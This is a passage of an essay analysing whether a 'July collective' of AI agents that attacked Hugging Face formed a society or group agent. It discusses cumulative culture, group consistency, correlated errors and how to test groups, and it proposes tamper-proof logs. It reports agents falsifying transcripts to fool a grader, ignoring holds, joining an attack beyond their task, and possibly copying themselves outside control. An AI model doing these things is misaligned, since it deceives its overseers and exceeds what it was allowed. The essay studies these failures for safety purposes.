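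The list does not fit every human case either, since the Inca ran a large empire without writing in the usual sense. Childe's criteria show how little the July collective resembled a Bronze Age city, which is a reason to be wary of comparisons with Macedon. But the claim that the agents were a civilisation depends more on whether their knowledge was accumulating, which the criteria do not measure.

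### Was the group's knowledge accumulating?

Alex Mesoudi and Alex Thornton address this question for humans and other animals in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (2018). Their four core criteria do not mention cities or wealth:

| Criterion | July collective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An individual changes a behaviour or product | Met | Agents introduced mailboxes, signatures and new tools |
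| Others learn the change socially | Met | At least one agent inspected a mailbox and copied it, and many reused shared code |
| What they learn improves performance | Partly met | The tools often worked, but did not raise scores on OpenAI's version of the test |
| The process repeats and produces further improvements | Partly met | Agents improved some tools several times, but only over a few days |

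The tools for falsifying transcripts are the best evidence for the last criterion. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 30 agents had used them successfully by the end of 9 July. At least a dozen agents worked on the tools, some of them extending what others had shared, and nearly a hundred reproduced the results. But getting better at falsifying transcripts did not help the agents pass. Human cultures also refine practices that have no real benefit, but Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria require an improvement in performance.

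They also list features that only some cumulative cultures have. One is that later inventions depend on earlier ones. The July collective had this feature, because the rule that GO messages needed a signature made sense only to agents that already used GO. Another is that a practice splits into different versions, and some agents did sign in slightly different ways.

Cumulative culture also has to outlast the generation that began it, but most of the July agents overlapped. The board's founder, for example, kept running after handing over to its successor, and tested a tool that appeared after the handover. The later agents are better evidence, because many of them arrived after the July collective's main coordinators had stopped. If Patel is right that the later agents used the earlier agents' work to gain more access, knowledge accumulated across generations. But Patel also infers that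 the later agents ran on a more capable model, which might have achieved as much without help.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing both the older and the newer model in a sealed environment, with an empty board and with a copy of the July board. If the newer model did just as well with an empty board, the inherited notes contributed little. If both models did much better with the July board, later agents were building on the work of earlier ones. Until someone runs such a test, there is not enough evidence to call the July collective a civilisation, but it is reasonable to call it a short-lived society, because newcomers learned its rules and the rules outlasted its main coordinators.

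### Is the group itself an agent?

A group can share a culture without forming a single agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) sets out three conditions for an agent, whether a person, a robot or a committee. It must represent how things are, have aims for how they should be, and act on its representations to bring those aims about. It must also do this with reasonable consistency.

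Consistency is harder for a group than it looks. Suppose three agents will run an experiment only if a grader reads their transcripts and they can fool it:

| | The grader reads transcripts | We can fool it | Run the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the group accepts both reasons for the experiment by majority vote and rejects the experiment itself. List and Pettit proved that no way of combining members' judgements can always avoid this inconsistency if it treats all members equally and applies the same rule to every question. A group can stay consistent by voting only on the reasons and accepting what follows. Here it would run the experiment, although two of its three members were against it. List and Pettit argue that this is why a group's judgements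 can differ from those of its members.

The July collective had no such procedure:

| Condition | July collective | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It represents its surroundings | Partly met | Agents posted and corrected claims about restarts, but no procedure settled what the group believed |
| It has aims | Partly met | Most agents wanted to get past the imagined grader, but the group had no agreed order of priorities |
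| It acts on them with reasonable consistency | Partly met | Agents assigned work and vetoed plans, but some ignored holds |

The group could also approve contradictory plans, because silence counted as consent. One agent could announce that it would replace a file and another that it would leave the file alone, and both plans could go ahead if nobody objected in time. A committee that kept minutes and voted regularly would be more likely to notice the contradiction.

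List and Pettit's conditions are demanding, but modelling a group as one agent can be useful even if the group does not fully meet them. Ananthaswamy describes how researchers in Canada and Germany showed that a group of simple agents following simple rules, like bees in a swarm, is mathematically equivalent to one larger agent that learns from several environments at once. This result may not apply to the July agents, because they could argue, change their plans and refuse.

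### Near-copies, short lives and a borrowed aim

Nearly all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on one model, which raises the question of whether they were separate members at all. They had different tasks, budgets and information, and these differences were enough to produce different roles and real disagreements. But near-copies tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them means less than agreement between strangers. If *n* agents each estimate something and their errors have a correlation *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

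n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. For 1,200 agents and a correlation of 0.1, this comes to about ten. The actual correlation is unknown, but a belief that hundreds of agents shared, such as the one about the grader, may have had much less support than their number suggested.

The agents' short lives are a smaller problem, because a society's rules can outlast its members, as TerraLingua's energy-sharing arrangement did. The July collective's rules had only a few days to outlast its agents, some of which ran for much of that time.

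The collective also could not create members. It grew when OpenAI started new agents, including sets on 10 and 11 July, and some of them found the board. A monastery also depends on recruits from outside, and we would still call it a community. But its members can invite outsiders and choose whom to admit, while the July collective had no say in how many agents OpenAI started or which model they used.

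Patel raises the possibility that the later agents set up copies of themselves outside OpenAI's control, but doubts that they did. According to Patel, roon replied that the infrastructure the agents took over was separate from the computers with access to the models' weights. A group that could run new copies of its members would be much more independent and more dangerous, whatever it was called.

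Paulo Carvão, a research fellow at Harvard quoted in mitú's *Did AI Agents Really Form a 'Civilization'?*, argues that "civilisation" is the wrong word because agents have no independent purpose and pursue only the goals we give them. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, likewise found no software agents that set their own goals without an overall goal from their developers.

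The July agents' aim of passing a test came from outside, but OpenAI had not asked them to deceive a grader, help agents with other tasks or give up their own chances of passing. An assigned goal can therefore lead to projects that nobody assigned. A stronger objection is that nearly all the members wanted the same thing. People in a society have many aims, and their rules have to settle conflicts between those aims. The July collective was more like an expedition, which may break up when it reaches its destination.

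Researchers could test whether a group would outlast its task by telling all its agents that they had passed and then leaving the agents and the board running. If the agents kept following their conventions and started new projects, the group would no longer depend on its original aim.

### Is it enough to test agents one at a time?

Developers need to know whether a group will behave in ways that tests of single agents cannot predict. Patel agrees that the danger does not depend on what the group is called. The addendum's main concern is whether smarter models could influence the training of their successors. Researchers can investigate this without deciding whether those models form a civilisation.

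*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that agents that behave well individually will not necessarily behave well as a group. Suppose a hundred fishing boats receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten keep fishing and bring home the day's whole catch. If turning back costs the crews income, fewer may do so next time.

The same could happen among agents even if none of them changed its behaviour. Suppose owners run more copies of agents that bring in more money, so that the number of agents that ignore warnings grows by half each round while the number that obey stays the same. After *n* rounds, the share that obeys is

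0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 1.5ⁿ).

It falls from 90% to 54% after five rounds and 14% after ten. Tests of each type of agent would give the same results throughout, because only the mix of types has changed.

The search for the imaginary contact list is a clearer example of Bariach and Law's argument than the July incident, because the agents that joined the search were not misbehaving, while many of those in July were already willing to cheat on their own. The July incident still shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on what others have done. Most agents on the board joined the attack within hours of the first foothold, so tests run the day before would have badly underestimated how many would take part.

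Groups of AI agents that are nothing like a society can also create large risks. Darius and colleagues study systemic risks, which threaten a whole system or a large part of society. In one of their scenarios, AI agents trading on an electricity market could make prices unstable by copying one another, or could learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. In another, about social welfare, interacting systems end up scoring people's behaviour although no one set out to build a scoring system. These scenarios help researchers decide what to test for, but they are not experiments and do not show how likely such outcomes are.

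Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour that nobody can deduce from the individual components. This definition is too strict for some groups of language models, such as Baumann and Starnini's networks, because tests of single agents could predict their average behaviour. Developers should therefore start by testing single agents with many different messages and histories, which takes fairly few resources. They also need to test whole groups when agents can change their tools or rules, because the agents may create situations that the single-agent tests did not include.

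Tests of whole groups are expensive because the members affect one another, so a group counts as only one trial. If none of *n* groups causes an incident, a true incident rate of *p* is still plausible as long as

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05,

using the usual 5% threshold. After 20 groups without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. It takes about 300 groups to bring this down to 1%, which would mean about 360,000 agents if each group were as large as the July collective. Developers could use smaller groups to see whether the risk rises with size, and keep the largest tests for conditions that already look risky. They should also include different models and a few deliberately harmful agents, since Bariach and Law expect real environments to contain both.

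### Who is responsible for a group's acts?

Some critics fear that calling the agents a "civilisation" shifts the blame from OpenAI to them. mitú cites reporting by The Verge that people were already using the word to present a corporate security failure as the act of an independent system. But the company's responsibility does not depend on what the agents were like. Goedecke argues that if overenthusiastic interns had hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have been to blame even though interns have minds. Many legal systems hold employers liable for what employees do at work, and owners liable for harm their dangerous animals cause.

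List and Pettit think we can also hold a group responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options and has control over what it does. The July collective faced such choices. Some of its members judged the attack to be outside their task, but the group had no regular way to reach a moral judgement. It also had little control over agents that ignored its rules. Even if it had met the conditions, it had no money to pay damages, and most of its members had stopped running before anyone could have called them to account. List and Pettit also hold that a group's responsibility does not relieve its designers of their own.

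How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on who chose the tasks, who knew about the earlier boards and who could have stopped the run. OpenAI's account of the warnings its staff received provides part of the answer. The limits of the outside investigation also matter. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, quoted by mitú, compared them to letting an aircraft manufacturer limit the scope of its own crash investigation.

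Answering such questions also requires records that the agents cannot change. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar would prefer accounts of such incidents to read like crash reports. Haldar also argues that companies should store agents' logs where the agents cannot write to them and monitor the network traffic of the agents' isolated environments. Companies could do both without deciding what to call the agents.

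An essay published by OpenAI describes, without using the word, agents that went beyond their tasks and built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators had not anticipated or authorised. This description includes the facts about the group that matter most for safety, but it does not mention who left the agents the opportunity to do this, which shows that a neutral description can also leave out the people responsible.

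Researchers could test whether the word "civilisation" shifts blame. They could give readers accounts of the July incident that differ only in whether they use the word and whether they mention OpenAI's earlier warnings. If the word made readers blame OpenAI less even when they knew about the warnings, the critics would have a good reason to avoid it. If the warnings made much more difference than the word, it would be more important for writers to include what the company knew than to worry about what to call the agents.
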